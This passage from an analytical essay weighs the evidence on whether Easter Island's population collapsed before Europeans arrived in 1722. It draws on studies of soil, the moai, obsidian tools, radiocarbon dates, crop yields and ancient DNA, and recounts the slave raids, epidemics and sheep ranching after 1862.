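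Hunt and Lipo reply that the soil was poor before anyone arrived, because rain had been washing nutrients out of it for millennia. Burning the palms briefly supplied crops with nutrients. After that, the islanders kept their fields productive by spreading stones over the ground and digging them in. Freshly broken rock slowly releases minerals. A layer of stones also keeps the soil moist and disturbs the wind near the ground, which makes the days cooler and the nights warmer for the plants. The islanders grew bananas and other tall crops inside small walled gardens called *manavai*, where they added ash and household waste.

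Hunt and Lipo argue that replacing palms with sweet potatoes raised the island's carrying capacity, because rats took most of the palm nuts. It seems plausible to me that a well-kept garden could feed more people than a palm grove, but whether the gain lasted depends on how much soil the islanders lost and how much work the stones required. Some studies suggest that people abandoned certain fields, or used them less, in the early 1600s, possibly because of drought or exhausted soil.

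Other fields stayed in use for centuries. *Identification of breadfruit (Artocarpus altilis) and South American crops* cites excavations suggesting that people farmed the slopes of the statue quarry from the fourteenth century until the early nineteenth. Rull's 2019 review also finds no significant decline in farming before Europeans came. Together with the crops that the Dutch described, this is fairly strong evidence against a lasting, island-wide failure of agriculture, though it does not rule out bad decades for farming, particularly during the drought.

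The critics' case is weaker on canoes. Hunt and Lipo say that palm trunks are soft and spongy inside, and so useless for boats. But Orliac's charcoal includes other trees, among them *Alphitonia*, which can grow to 30 metres, and *Elaeocarpus*, which reaches 15. If those grew on the island, losing them would have mattered to boat-builders even if losing the palms did not. Rull cautions that most of the species in the charcoal are missing from the pollen record. Some may have been driftwood or trees that the settlers planted, although plants pollinated by animals often leave little pollen.

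Archaeologists have also looked for signs of hunger in food remains. In *Re-evaluating Claims of Subsistence Change and Ecological Collapse on Rapa Nui*, Lipo and Hunt (2025) reanalysed animal bones from all the major excavations at Anakena beach and attributed the apparent changes in diet to the way the deposits formed and to differences in method. Yet their rat study uses a 93 per cent fall in rat remains at the same site to argue that people did not turn to rats when other food ran out. If the way deposits form can distort the record of other animals, it might have distorted the record of rats too. *Diet of the prehistoric population of Rapa Nui* describes the evidence on diet as scattered and poorly preserved, so neither side should rely on it heavily.

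The damage to wildlife is not in doubt. The island lost perhaps six species of land bird, most of its seabirds and more than 20 kinds of tree and shrub. Hunt and Lipo call this an ecological catastrophe but deny that it was a catastrophe for the people.

### Did moving the statues use up the forest?

The Rapanui carved more than 900 statues, or moai, and moved many of them several kilometres without wheels or draught animals. Several researchers thought that they laid the statues on wooden sledges and dragged them over logs. EXARC, a society for experimental archaeology, describes two trials which show that such methods can work. Charles Love moved a replica 45 metres on a sledge and rollers, and in 1998 Jo Anne Van Tilburg's team moved one 70 metres on a sledge over a wooden ladder.

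Hunt and Lipo think the islanders walked the statues upright instead. Teams on either side pull ropes in turn, so the statue rocks from one edge of its base to the other and swings forward a little each time. *The Walking Moai Hypothesis* (Lipo and Hunt, 2025) describes a test in which 18 people moved a 4.35-tonne replica 100 metres in 40 minutes. At that pace, 10 kilometres would take about 67 hours of walking.

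They also studied 962 statues, concentrating on 62 that lie along the old roads. These have wide, D-shaped bases and lean forward, which makes them easier to walk. The islanders recut statues before setting them up on platforms, and Lipo and Hunt say earlier attempts to move statues upright did badly because they copied the proportions of the finished statues. Just over half of the road statues lie within 2 kilometres of the quarry, and the number falls with distance as expected if every stretch of road carried a similar risk of an accident.

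That pattern suggests that the statues fell in transit rather than being placed there for a ceremony. By itself it doesn't show that they were upright, because a statue can also break on a sledge. The way they lie is better evidence that they were. Scientific American's *Easter Island Statues Might Have Been "Walked" Out of Quarry* reports that they tend to lie on their backs where the road climbs away from the quarry and on their faces where it descends, as they would if they had toppled while standing.

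Critics object that the ground in the trials was smoother than the island's and question whether the islanders had enough rope. In Live Science's *Easter Island statues may have 'walked' thanks to 'pendulum dynamics'*, the archaeologist Sue Hamilton says the experiments show that upright movement was possible but do "not prove that it happened". She suggests that the road statues might be shaped differently because they served another ceremonial purpose. Lipo and Hunt respond that no critic has offered an alternative that explains all the evidence. They also cite the Rapanui tradition that the statues walked, although Hunt gives little credit to the traditions of war and famine.

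Walking is probably the better explanation, at least for statues of moderate size, but how the statues were moved makes little difference to the fate of the forest. If the islanders had used sledges and rollers, and worn out 100 palms on each of 962 statues, they would have used fewer than 100,000 trees, or about half a per cent of Mieth and Bork's estimate of 20 million. Even if the real forest was only a tenth as large, the statues would account for about 5 per cent of it. They could have done more damage indirectly, since farmers would have cleared land to feed the carvers and hauliers.

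### Were the obsidian points weapons?

Archaeologists have found large numbers of *mata'a*, stemmed blades of black volcanic glass. Early researchers took them for spearheads and saw them as proof of the wars described in Rapanui tradition.

In 2016 Lipo and colleagues compared the outlines of more than 400 *mata'a* and found that their shapes vary widely, with many broad or rounded. Spearheads would be expected to be narrow, pointed and fairly regular, because they have to pierce. Lipo's team concluded that the *mata'a* were general-purpose tools for jobs such as cultivation and ritual scarring of the skin. Rull also cites a 2018 study by Christopher Stevenson and a colleague, which suggests that islanders used *mata'a* and stone adzes to clear forest.

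This weakens the case for war but doesn't show that the island was peaceful. A broad blade can still wound someone, and members of Cook's expedition saw obsidian-tipped spears in 1774, so some *mata'a* were probably weapons, at least by then. The fallen statues are also weak evidence of fighting in the 1600s, because the Dutch saw statues standing in 1722 and reports of toppled ones come from later visits.

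## Did the population of Easter Island crash before Europeans arrived?

Nobody counted the Rapanui before 1722, and Europeans who visited in the eighteenth century only guessed that there were about 1,500 to 3,000 of them. The ecocide thesis can be right only if the island once held many more.

In *Rain, Sun, Soil, and Sweat*, Puleston, Ladefoged and colleagues (2017) list estimates of Easter Island's peak population by Diamond, the archaeologist Jo Anne Van Tilburg, the historian Steven Fischer and the demographer Jean-Louis Rallu, and add their own. The last column below gives the share of each estimated peak that would have remained if 3,000 people were alive in 1722.

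| Estimate | Peak population | Share left in 1722 |
|---|---|---|
| Van Tilburg (1994) | 7,000–9,000 | 33–43% |
| Fischer (2005) | 12,000 | 25% |
| Diamond (2005) | 15,000 | 20% |
| Puleston and colleagues | 17,500 | 17% |
| Diamond (1995) | 20,000 | 15% |
| Rallu (2007) | 25,650 | 12% |

By all these estimates, the island lost more than half its people. But the archaeologist Atholl Anderson warned in 2002 that all such figures were "entirely speculative". Some researchers borrow population densities from other Polynesian islands, most of which are warmer and sunnier and had neighbours to trade with. Others count house remains, but they rarely know how many people lived in each house or which houses were occupied at the same time. Lipo, DiNapoli and Hunt (2018), in a commentary on *Rain, Sun, Soil, and Sweat*, suspect that many writers favoured large population estimates because they thought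 it took hundreds or thousands of workers to make and move the statues.

The later settlement date also makes a high peak population harder to reach. If 100 settlers landed in 1250, they would have had to increase by 1.4 per cent a year, doubling every 48 years, to reach 15,000 by 1600. That is fast, but possible for a small group on empty land. Diamond's chronology has people on the island by 900, so half that rate would have been enough. Settlers who came in 1250 would also have needed only about 0.7 per cent a year to reach 3,000 by 1722.

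Researchers have used three kinds of evidence to study Easter Island's population. Radiocarbon dates and ancient DNA can show whether the population rose or fell, and estimates of food production can suggest how many people the island could support. None of the three can show how many people actually lived there.

### Radiocarbon dates

Archaeologists can date charcoal from an old hearth or garden by measuring how much radiocarbon, a slowly decaying form of carbon, it still contains. If larger populations light more fires and leave more rubbish, the periods when they lived should produce more dates. Researchers therefore add up the dates from a region to make a summed probability distribution, and read its rises and falls as changes in population.

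The method has an obvious weakness on Rapa Nui. The grasses and other soft plants that the islanders burned after about 1650 probably left less charcoal than wood did. Fewer dates after 1650 might therefore mean less wood rather than fewer people.

*Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*, by the ecologist Mauricio Lima and colleagues (2020), makes the fullest case for a decline. They added up 244 dates from 95 archaeological sites. The resulting curve climbs steeply from about 1150, then falls twice before Europeans came, in 1430–1550 and 1640–1700.

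To explain the falls, they used a model of a population N that grows towards a limit K:

N(next) = N × exp[r(1 − N/K)]

Each step is 30 years, about one generation, and r is the growth rate when N is far below K. In the simplest version, K is constant. In the others, it depends on the amount of palm pollen in the mud at Rano Raraku, on an index of Pacific climate, or on both. If K drops below N, the bracket becomes negative and the population shrinks.

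A drought therefore does more damage when the population is closer to its limit. If a drought cuts K by a fifth, a young colony at a tenth of the limit sees N/K rise from 0.10 to 0.125, and its growth hardly slows. In a population already at the limit, N/K rises from 1 to 1.25, and deaths begin to outnumber births. Lima and colleagues conclude that a drying climate and the loss of palms lowered the island's limit just when the population had reached it.

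The simplest version of the model accounted for 61 per cent of the variation in their curve, and the versions with a changing limit accounted for about 90 per cent. But they fitted the models to only 22 points, one every 30 years from 1130 to 1760. They had also smoothed the curve with a 100-year moving average, so neighbouring points share most of their data. Over those centuries palm pollen mostly declined and the climate index mostly rose, and almost any other steady trend might have improved the fit too.

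The climate index is also a rough guide to the island's weather. In modern records its correlation with yearly rainfall on Rapa Nui is −0.34, so it explains only about 12 per cent of the variation.

### How a calibration curve can create a false peak

Researchers have to convert radiocarbon ages to calendar dates because the amount of radiocarbon in the air has varied. They use a calibration curve built from samples of known age, such as tree rings. Since every measurement has some error, the result is a range of possible years, whose width depends on how steep the curve is.

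A measurement with an error of 30 years either way covers 60 radiocarbon years. Those correspond to 30 calendar years on a steep stretch of the calibration curve, where radiocarbon ages change by two years for every calendar year, and to 120 on a flat stretch, where they change by only half a year. Each sample adds the same area to the sum, so a sample from the steep stretch makes a hump four times as tall as one from the flat stretch.

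A few samples from a steep stretch can therefore look like a boom. If a flat stretch follows, its samples spread out thinly and look like a crash, even if the population never changed. With thousands of samples these effects would mostly average out, but Rapa Nui has only a few hundred.

The radiocarbon calibration curve for the Southern Hemisphere has this awkward shape around the time of the first decline in Lima's population curve. According to DiNapoli and colleagues, the calibration curve is steep from about 1375 to 1500 and then levels off, with several wiggles. Lima's curve peaks around 1420 and begins its first decline soon afterwards.

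DiNapoli and colleagues found other problems with Lima's analysis. Lima's team grouped dates from the same site so that a heavily studied place would not have too much weight. But excavators had recorded the settlement at Anakena under about 15 slightly different names, and the analysis treated these as separate sites. It also included about 70 dates from statue platforms, which reflect building activity and may be weak evidence of population size.

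Lima's team compared their curve with a straight upward trend and found significantly more dates between 1250 and 1530 than the trend predicted. Most of the first decline, the supposed collapse, happened while the curve was still above the trend.

### Steady growth, with a small sample

DiNapoli and colleagues used 201 dates from 47 places, keeping only those from houses or from the remains of farming and other food-getting. They tested the same four versions of the model differently. For each version, they simulated 250,000 population histories, varying the growth rate and the effects of palms and climate. From each history they drew simulated radiocarbon samples with realistic errors, calibrated them and added them up. They then kept the 1,000 histories whose curves were closest to the real one. This approach, called approximate Bayesian computation, makes the simulated and real data comparable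 because the calibration curve distorts both.

In all four versions, the population grew steadily until 1722. All four fitted the data about equally well, so we cannot tell from them which is right. The estimated effects of palms and climate were close to zero, but so uncertain that the true effects could have been helpful or harmful.

In the simplest version of the model, the typical fit starts in 1150 with the population at 6 per cent of its limit, and the population grows by 0.8 per cent a year when there is plenty of room. By my calculation, it then reaches about 86 per cent of the limit by 1722. With a limit of 3,500 people, that means about 210 people in 1150 and 3,000 in 1722. However, radiocarbon dates show only relative change, and the same curve would fit a limit of 10,000 just as well. The case for a small population depends on both the steady growth and the European visitors'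 reports.

None of the four versions in this test allows a sudden crash from war or disease, because the population can fall only if palms or climate lower its limit. DiNapoli and colleagues therefore showed that a history without a crash fits the dates, but not that every history with a crash fails to fit them.

A rough calculation suggests that the dates could fail to show a loss of half the population for a century, but would clearly show a loss of four-fifths. Grouping reduced the 201 dates to 110 independent ones over 650 years, or about 17 a century. Chance alone would make that number vary by about four either way. Losing half the population for a century would lower the count by eight or nine, only about twice the usual variation. Losing four-fifths would leave three or four dates.

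Radiocarbon dating is also imprecise around 1680, the date many writers give for the crash. After about 1650, the calibration curve reverses direction so often that radiocarbon dating can barely distinguish 1680 from 1780.

Both teams took most of their dates from a collection that the archaeologist Mara Mulrooney published in 2013, so they disagree mainly about method. Mulrooney had already simulated two histories, one in which people lived on the island without interruption and one with a collapse around 1680, and had found that dates from settlements did not match the collapse.

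### Places that people left

Another set of dates comes from obsidian and doesn't rely on radiocarbon. When someone chips a flake of obsidian, the fresh surface begins to absorb water, and the damp layer thickens over the centuries. In 2015 the archaeologist Christopher Stevenson and colleagues used the thickness of this layer to date 428 pieces of obsidian, which they took as a record of where people were living and farming.

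UC Santa Barbara's *Easter Island Mystery* reports that before Europeans arrived in 1722, people had abandoned a very dry area near the north-west coast and a wet inland area with poor soil. In the north-east, where rainfall was moderate and the soil fairly rich, a robust population lived on well after that date.

Both sides cite this study. Stevenson and colleagues concluded that it counts against an island-wide collapse, whereas Lima and colleagues point out that land use slowed in places around 1380–1430 and again from about 1660, roughly when their own curve falls. The two readings are compatible if people moved from the worst land to better land. The study covered only three areas, so it cannot show whether everyone who left found somewhere else to live, and the island's total population may still have fallen.

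### How many people could the island feed?

Puleston and colleagues estimated how many people the island could feed by working out how much sweet potato it could grow. They set up six weather stations, sampled soils and identified 3,134 hectares, about 19 per cent of the island, as suitable for the crop. A tonne of sweet potato a year provides about 2,800 kilocalories a day, roughly what one person needs, so the number of tonnes the island could produce each year is approximately the number of people it could feed.

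The sweet potato yield depends mostly on nitrogen, and nobody knows how much the soil received. Rain brings a little, and microbes that break down sugar cane and other dead plants add more, but researchers have measured the microbes' contribution only in Hawai'i. Puleston and colleagues tried a low rate of 4.8 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare a year and a high rate of 20. With continuous farming, the low rate gives about 1.5 tonnes of sweet potato per hectare and the high rate about 5.1. The island could feed roughly 4,600 people at the low rate and 16,000 at the high rate.

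They then added a model of births and deaths and varied how many people farmed, how long fields lay fallow, whether an elite took a share, and whether people limited their families. The low-nitrogen runs averaged about 3,500 people and the high-nitrogen runs about 17,500, with a maximum of 29,120. These assumptions matter because the largest populations in the model are short of food. In one high-nitrogen case, when islanders had fewer children as soon as food ran short, the population was 36 per cent smaller but everyone had enough to eat.

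Puleston and colleagues thought the true maximum was probably nearer 17,500, though they acknowledged having no clear evidence for either nitrogen rate. To check whether the high figures were plausible, they applied the population densities of farmland on Hawai'i and Maui to Rapa Nui, which gave about 8,200 and 12,200 people. Both islands have some irrigated land and a better climate for sweet potatoes, so these figures are probably too high for Rapa Nui.

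Lipo and colleagues objected that the choice of 17,500 was arbitrary. An average over many runs depends on which runs the researchers include, so it is not a best estimate. The low-nitrogen average, for instance, excludes the 12 runs out of 36 in which the population died out or stayed below 150. Including them would make the average 2,650.

They also objected that every year in the model is the same. Real harvests vary, and a good year doesn't fully make up for an equally bad one. If a population grows by 10 per cent one year and shrinks by 10 per cent the next, it ends up 1 per cent smaller than it began. Puleston and colleagues agree that variable weather would lower their estimates, but they also left out fish, birds and other crops, which would raise them.

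Some evidence suggests that the islanders improved their soil. *Diet of the prehistoric population of Rapa Nui* reports high levels of a heavy form of nitrogen in human remains. The islanders could have got these levels only by eating crops from heavily managed ground. This makes the lowest estimates of crop yields a little less likely, but does not show how large the harvests were.

Even if the island could have fed 17,500 people, it may never have held that many. Puleston earlier estimated that a small starting population would take about 400 years to reach its limit, so settlers who came in 1250 would have reached it around 1650. The population would then have had to fall by more than four-fifths within about 70 years to be down to 3,000 when the Dutch arrived.

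### A smaller area of rock gardens

In *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis* (2024), Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues tried to settle the question by mapping the island's rock gardens, which are plots covered with stones. An earlier team had estimated from satellite images that the gardens covered 4.9 to 21.1 square kilometres, but their map was only about 60 per cent accurate and wrongly showed some modern roads and lava flows as gardens.

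Davis's team used shortwave infrared images, which distinguish minerals and damp soil better. They trained a computer program on gardens that archaeologists had found on foot. The program classified about 82 per cent of the test samples correctly and identified only 0.76 square kilometres of gardens, less than half a per cent of the island.

Davis and colleagues calculated that the gardens could have fed at most 3,901 people, and about 2,000 on average across different assumptions. They added 50% to the average to account for fish and crops grown elsewhere, which gave about 3,000 people, the same as the visitors' highest guess. In an article from Columbia Climate School, Davis said this showed that the population could never have been as big as some earlier estimates.

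The calculation mistakenly uses an area of 760 hectares, but 0.76 square kilometres is 76 hectares. Archaeology magazine's *How Many People Lived on Rapa Nui?* confirms the smaller figure, giving the area of the gardens as 185 acres, or about 75 hectares. With the correct area, every population estimate is a tenth as large. The table shows how many people each area of land could feed if the islanders farmed it continuously and ate only sweet potatoes.

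| Land | Area (hectares) | People fed, low nitrogen | People fed, high nitrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All suitable farmland (Puleston and colleagues) | 3,134 | 4,600 | 16,100 |
| Rock gardens, earlier map | 490–2,110 | 700–3,100 | 2,500–10,800 |
| Rock gardens, as Davis and colleagues entered them | 760 | 1,100 | 3,900 |
| Rock gardens, as Davis and colleagues mapped them | 76 | 110 | 390 |

The corrected figure cannot be an upper limit on the population. Increasing the corrected average by half to account for other food gives only about 300 people, a tenth of the visitors' highest estimate. Either the Rapanui grew most of their crops outside the gardens on the new map, or many gardens are missing from it.

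Some gardens have probably been destroyed, and the map probably misses others. Farms and buildings have disturbed about 25 square kilometres of the island, including the area around its only town, and the map leaves out anything smaller than 10 square metres. Davis and colleagues accept that some gardens have gone, but they think the loss was small. Critics told Archaeology magazine that the map misses known gardens on the slopes of a large volcano and ignores other kinds of farming. In Smithsonian magazine's *Easter Island Did Not Collapse From Overuse of Resources After All*, Stevenson objects that the map greatly underestimates both the gardens and the number of people who could have lived on the island.

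The comparison with Puleston's estimate has another flaw. Puleston's 3,134 hectares are all the land that could grow sweet potatoes, and only 245 of them came from the earlier map of rock gardens. Removing all 245 would lower the estimate by only about 8 per cent. The smaller garden area therefore gives little reason to reject a large population, and the food evidence as a whole is compatible with anything from about 3,000 people to well over 10,000.

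### Ancient DNA

A crash should also leave a trace in the genomes of the survivors' descendants. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues looked for one in a Paris museum's remains of 15 Rapanui. Collectors had taken most of the remains from the island by 1877 and the rest by 1935. Radiocarbon dating and the collection dates suggest that these people were typically born around 1800, after the supposed crash but before the slave raids and epidemics of the 1860s.

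The University of Copenhagen's *Easter Island population collapse never happened* (2024) gives the simplest explanation of the method, which is that a smaller population has less genetic diversity. But a population loses diversity slowly, at a rate of about 1/(2N) per generation, where N is its effective size. Only about five generations separate 1650 from 1800, so even if the effective size had dropped to 1,000, the islanders would have lost only about 5/2,000 of their diversity, or a quarter of a per cent.

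Moreno-Mayar and colleagues therefore used a more sensitive clue. Parents pass on their chromosomes in shuffled pieces, which get shorter with every generation. In a small population, many people share recent ancestors and inherit some of the same long pieces, so genetic variants that lie far apart on a chromosome occur together more often than expected by chance. Links between variants that lie closer together reflect population size in earlier generations. A program called HapNe-LD compares links over different distances and can estimate how effective population size has changed over the past 100 generations.

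The resulting curve reaches its lowest point about 28 generations before these people were born, then rises steadily, with no dip in the 1600s.

A smooth curve alone does not rule out a crash, because the method might have smoothed the crash out. To check, the team simulated the genomes of populations with known histories. Every simulated population went through one bottleneck when a small group settled the island. Some went through a second in the 1600s, which reduced them to 10 per cent, 50 per cent or some other share of their previous size. The team then ran HapNe-LD on the simulated genomes and compared the resulting curves with the curve from the real genomes.

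Simulated histories with no second bottleneck fitted best, and those in which only 10 to 50 per cent of the population survived did not match. The probability that chance alone would produce such a large difference in fit between these and the milder histories was below 1 in 100,000. That figure describes how well the test separates the two groups of simulations, not the probability that a crash happened.

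The team also examined the stretches of the genome where a person's two copies are identical because the parents shared an ancestor. In total, these were about eight times as long as in people from Europe and Asia, but most of the individual stretches were short. This suggests that the population had been small for a long time and that close relatives seldom had children together. Simulations in which the population fell to a fifth of its size or less did not match this pattern either.

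If the population peaked at Diamond's figure of 15,000, 10 to 20 per cent of the islanders were left when Europeans arrived, depending on which visitor's guess we believe. Both tests reject a fall that large. The first test also rejects a fall that left between 20 and 50 per cent, but the second does not.

### Weak points in the genetic evidence

Effective population size differs from the number of people alive, and Moreno-Mayar and colleagues warn against converting one into the other. The timing of the curve's low point supports their warning: assuming 29 years per generation, it falls around 990, at least a century and a half before anyone settled the island. The low point may partly reflect earlier voyages on which small groups founded new colonies, or the method may be imprecise about dates.

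The growth rate is also surprisingly low, at less than 0.3 per cent a year in the best-fitting histories. At that rate a population only quadruples between 1250 and 1722, so 3,000 people in 1722 would imply more than 700 settlers. It seems unlikely that so many came by canoe. The number of people probably grew faster than the effective population size, so the curve is better evidence for the direction of change than for its speed.

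The simulations also assume that a population recovers slowly after a crash. If half the islanders died in a famine but the population recovered within two generations, the genetic trace would be fainter and the test might not detect the crash. However, a crash like that would not support the ecocide thesis, which requires the population to have still been low when the Dutch arrived.

The sample is small, but each genome contains pieces from a great many ancestors, and the team found no close relatives among the 15 people. A more important limitation is that these people lived after Europeans arrived in 1722, and in their genomes a crash in 1740 would look much like one in 1680. But the genomes show no crash at either date, so this limitation does not weaken the case against a crash before Europeans arrived.

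About a tenth of these people's ancestry was Native American, from contact that the team dates to between about 1250 and 1430. Such mixing also makes distant variants turn up together, which is another reason the team relied on simulations rather than simply reading the curve. The contact also means that the Rapanui were not always as cut off as Diamond's comparison with humanity in space suggests.

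### The case for a smaller decline

The population may still have declined by a smaller amount before Europeans arrived. The 1640–1700 decline in Lima's curve falls within the drought that Stein and colleagues dated to about 1550–1720. It also coincides with when people stopped using some of the land in Stevenson's study. A drought that forced people to abandon the driest fields could well have reduced the population by a fifth or a quarter, and a decline of that size could not be reliably detected from the radiocarbon dates or the genomes. The earlier decline is harder to defend because it began a century before the drought.

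Lima and colleagues use the word "collapse" and think that the population had outgrown its food supply, but that the changing climate triggered the collapse. They do not consider deforestation a cause in itself, so this would not quite be ecocide. They also conclude that the Rapanui were resilient for more than a thousand years, which is close to what their critics say.

Bahn and Flenley suggested that fighting reduced the population, but the skeletons give this little support. Lipo and colleagues report few fatal injuries and no fortifications, and argue that 17,500 people competing for food on such a small island would have left more signs of war. A few violent decades in a much smaller population are harder to rule out.

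Others no longer claim that the population crashed but still see a social crisis. Rull argues that drought drove people from the coast to Rano Kao and that they stopped building monuments. DiNapoli and colleagues reply that most of their dates come from coastal settlements, where activity did not decline, and that islanders could drink the fresh groundwater that seeps out along the shore. They also cite evidence that people kept building monuments after Europeans arrived.

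Such a crisis would still count as a collapse under Diamond's definition, and genomes cannot rule it out. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues acknowledge that genomes cannot show how badly people damaged the island.

### How large a crash can we rule out?

The genetic evidence is the strongest of the three kinds, and it makes a lasting loss of more than half the population very unlikely. The radiocarbon dates are consistent with this, but on their own they could rule out only a much larger loss. The food estimates neither support nor contradict this conclusion, because the island may have been able to feed far more people than ever lived there.

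The peak population this implies depends on the visitors' guesses. If 3,000 people were alive in 1722, the population had probably never been above 6,000, which is lower than every estimate in the first table. Van Tilburg's lower figure of 7,000 could still be right if the Dutch missed a few hundred people. Diamond's 15,000 would require at least 7,500 people on the island in 1722, two and a half times the highest guess.

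A fall from 4,500 to 3,000 people remains possible. If it happened between 1640 and 1700, the population shrank by about 0.7 per cent a year, more than three times as fast as on Brander and Taylor's simulated island. Harvests would have failed, people would have died early, and families would have abandoned land their grandparents had farmed. But the island would still have supported two-thirds of its earlier population after losing nearly all its trees.

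## What happened to the Rapanui after 1722?

Between 1862 and 1877, the number of Rapanui living on their island fell from perhaps 3,000 to about 110. Slave raids, smallpox and forced removals caused this crash, roughly two centuries after the last large forest disappeared. It is the only population crash on Rapa Nui with written records from the time.

### Four brief visits

The Europeans who described the island in the eighteenth century hardly knew it. Literary Hub's *What Europeans Found on the Most Isolated Island in the World* puts their total time ashore between 1722 and 1786 at no more than a week.

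The Dutch came ashore once, on 10 April 1722, in a party of 134 armed men. *Extract from the Official Log of Mr Jacob Roggeveen* gives their commander's account of the landing. An islander grabbed the muzzle of a sailor's gun, others picked up stones, and men at the back of the column opened fire without orders, killing 10 or 12 people. The islanders then brought food, and the Dutch paid for about 60 chickens and 30 bunches of bananas. Roggeveen thought the islanders tall and muscular, with excellent teeth. He saw them light fires in front of the statues and squat with bowed heads, so at least some of the old worship survived.

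Roggeveen gave no figure for the population. Utrecht University's *Claiming Easter Island* (2020) reports that the environmental scientist Jan Boersema studied Roggeveen's log and estimated at most 2,000 to 3,000 people. The figure of 3,000 for 1722, which many calculations about the island depend on, is therefore a modern estimate.

Two Spanish ships spent a week at the island in November 1770 and claimed it for their king. More than 400 islanders came aboard one frigate in a single day, according to the chief pilot's log in Agüera y Infanzon's *Ship logs of 1770 voyage of Captain Don Felipe González* (published in 1908). They brought plantains, roots and chickens. Some islanders signed the deed of annexation in a script of their own. Agüera believed their only weapons were sharp-edged stones, which had left scars on some of them.

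James Cook arrived in March 1774, short of fresh water and recovering from an illness. He stayed near the beach while his officers walked across the island. In *A Description of the Island, and its Produce, Situation, and Inhabitants*, Cook called the sweet potatoes the best he had ever tasted but found little else to praise. He reported hardly any wood, three or four flimsy canoes and only 600 or 700 people.

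Cook's figure is probably much too low. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues give a range of 1,500 to 3,000 people for eighteenth-century estimates, and his is far below it. If he were right and the population had not changed since 1770, well over half the islanders would have fitted on one Spanish frigate. More than two-thirds of the people Cook saw were male, and he suspected that many women had stayed out of sight.

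The Spaniards may have brought a disease that killed many people before Cook arrived, when no European was there to record it. But *From Genocide to Ecocide* (Peiser 2005) quotes Rollin, the surgeon on the French expedition of 1786, who met "a considerable population" instead of men exhausted by famine, and thought the land produced more food than they needed. Growing from 650 people to even 1,500 in twelve years would have required an increase of about 7 per cent a year, far faster than births alone allow. The missionary William Ellis, in *Polynesian Researches*, noted that the French saw more food and better houses than Cook had, including one house 310 feet long.

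### When did the statues fall?

According to Easter Island Travel's *History of Easter Island*, the Dutch reported only standing statues. But they saw only part of the island, so some statues elsewhere could already have fallen. The editor of Roggeveen's log also believed that Roggeveen saw the statues from several hundred yards away.

The first clear report of fallen statues comes from Cook's officers in 1774. In *Sequel of the Passage from New Zealand to Easter Island*, Cook describes three ruined platforms on the east side that had each held four statues. Nine of the twelve had fallen. Many statues elsewhere still stood, including one whose shadow sheltered nearly 30 people at lunch. A French expedition in 1838 was the last to report statues upright on a platform, and by 1868 none were still standing on one. Archaeologists re-erected the statues that stand on the platforms today.

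The toppling therefore went on for decades after Europeans arrived, and nobody has shown that it began earlier. War between clans is the usual explanation, although an earthquake or neglect could also have brought down some of the statues. Cook noticed that the islanders did not repair the crumbling platforms and concluded that they no longer worshipped the statues.

Archaeologists have also tried to date the end of platform building. In *A model-based approach to the tempo of "collapse"*, DiNapoli, Rieth and colleagues (2020) combined radiocarbon dates with the order in which builders added each part of a platform and with visitors' reports. They concluded that building increased rapidly sometime between the early 1300s and the mid-1400s, then continued steadily until after 1722. In a University of Arizona article, *Researchers Revise Timing of Easter Island's Societal Collapse*, DiNapoli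 said the evidence no longer supports the idea that monument building collapsed before Europeans arrived.

The exact end date is uncertain. The dates come from only 11 sites, and not all specialists accept the conclusion, according to Scientific American. Radiocarbon dating is also imprecise for this period. Steady building doesn't match the gradual decline that Stein and colleagues describe, but neither account includes a sudden stop in the 1600s.

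### Raids, smallpox and sheep

Peiser cites a count of at least 53 European ships that called at the island between 1722 and 1862. Some crews came to capture islanders. In 1805 the crew of an American schooner, the *Nancy*, fought the islanders and carried off 12 men and 10 women. Three more violent encounters followed between 1815 and 1825. In 1816 the islanders drove away a Russian expedition after a short visit, according to Easter Island Travel's *Ship logs and journals from Easter Island visits*. By the 1830s, whalers were reporting that sexually transmitted diseases were a constant danger on the island.

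The major raids began in October 1862, when raiders on two ships seized 150 people and sold them in Peru for about $300 each. Between December and the following March, raiders took an estimated 1,000 to 1,400 more, including the king and his son. Peiser reports, with some caution, that almost nine in ten of those taken died of disease and ill-treatment within months.

After international protests, Peru sent about 100 survivors home. Smallpox killed most of them at sea, and the 15 who landed brought it ashore. The ethnologist Alfred Métraux, whom Peiser quotes, wrote that there were too many bodies to bury in the family tombs. The surviving islanders fought over fields whose owners had gone or died. Famine followed, and about 600 people were left.

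Moreno-Mayar and colleagues say the raiders took a third of the population. If that third refers to those 1,000 to 1,400 captives, the island had about 3,000 to 4,200 people before the raids, at least as many as Boersema estimates for 1722. This is only a rough check, because whoever first calculated the fraction may have started from an assumed population.

Missionaries arrived in 1864 and gathered the survivors into a few settlements. Then a French adventurer, Jean-Baptiste Dutrou-Bornier, wanted the island for sheep. He and John Brander, a merchant in Tahiti, agreed to ship all the remaining Rapanui to Tahiti. Dutrou-Bornier burned their huts and had their sweet potatoes pulled out of the ground three times to starve them into leaving. Other islanders left with the missionaries. By 1877 only about 110 people remained on the island, although some of those who had left were still alive elsewhere.

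| Year | People on the island | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1722 | at most 2,000–3,000 | Boersema's estimate |
| 1774 | 600–700 | Cook's guess, probably much too low |
| 1862 | 3,000–4,200 | calculated from the number kidnapped |
| about 1864 | 600 | Métraux |
| 1877 | 110 | estimate after the removals |
| 1964 | 1,000 | a visitor's figure, quoted by Peiser |

A fall from 3,000 people to 110 in 15 years averages about 20 per cent a year, roughly 30 times as fast as the smaller decline that may have happened in the 1600s.

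Chile annexed the island in 1888. From 1903 to 1953 the Williamson-Balfour company ran most of it as a sheep ranch, and the Rapanui had to live in the village of Hanga Roa. Peiser quotes a visitor who described a barbed-wire fence with two gates, which guards locked at six in the evening. Nobody could pass through without the Chilean military commander's permission. The visitor wrote that these rules had hardly changed by 1964.

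The bare landscape that modern archaeologists found was partly the result of sheep ranching. The sheep ate seedlings and exposed the soil to wind and rain. The toromiro, a small tree that had survived the loss of the palms, died out in the wild in the twentieth century. Even Flenley thought sheep and goats might have killed the last palms.

### How a recent disaster could look like an old one

Even before the raids, visitors inferred that the island had lost a golden age. Forster, a naturalist on Cook's voyage, thought the statues so out of proportion to the nation's strength that they must be "the remains of better times". In *Respect versus contempt for evidence*, Flenley, Butler and Bahn accuse Hunt and Lipo of ignoring his testimony. His account deserves attention as a description of what he saw, but his inference depended on how many people he thought it took to make and move a statue,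 and his expedition counted only 600 or 700 inhabitants.

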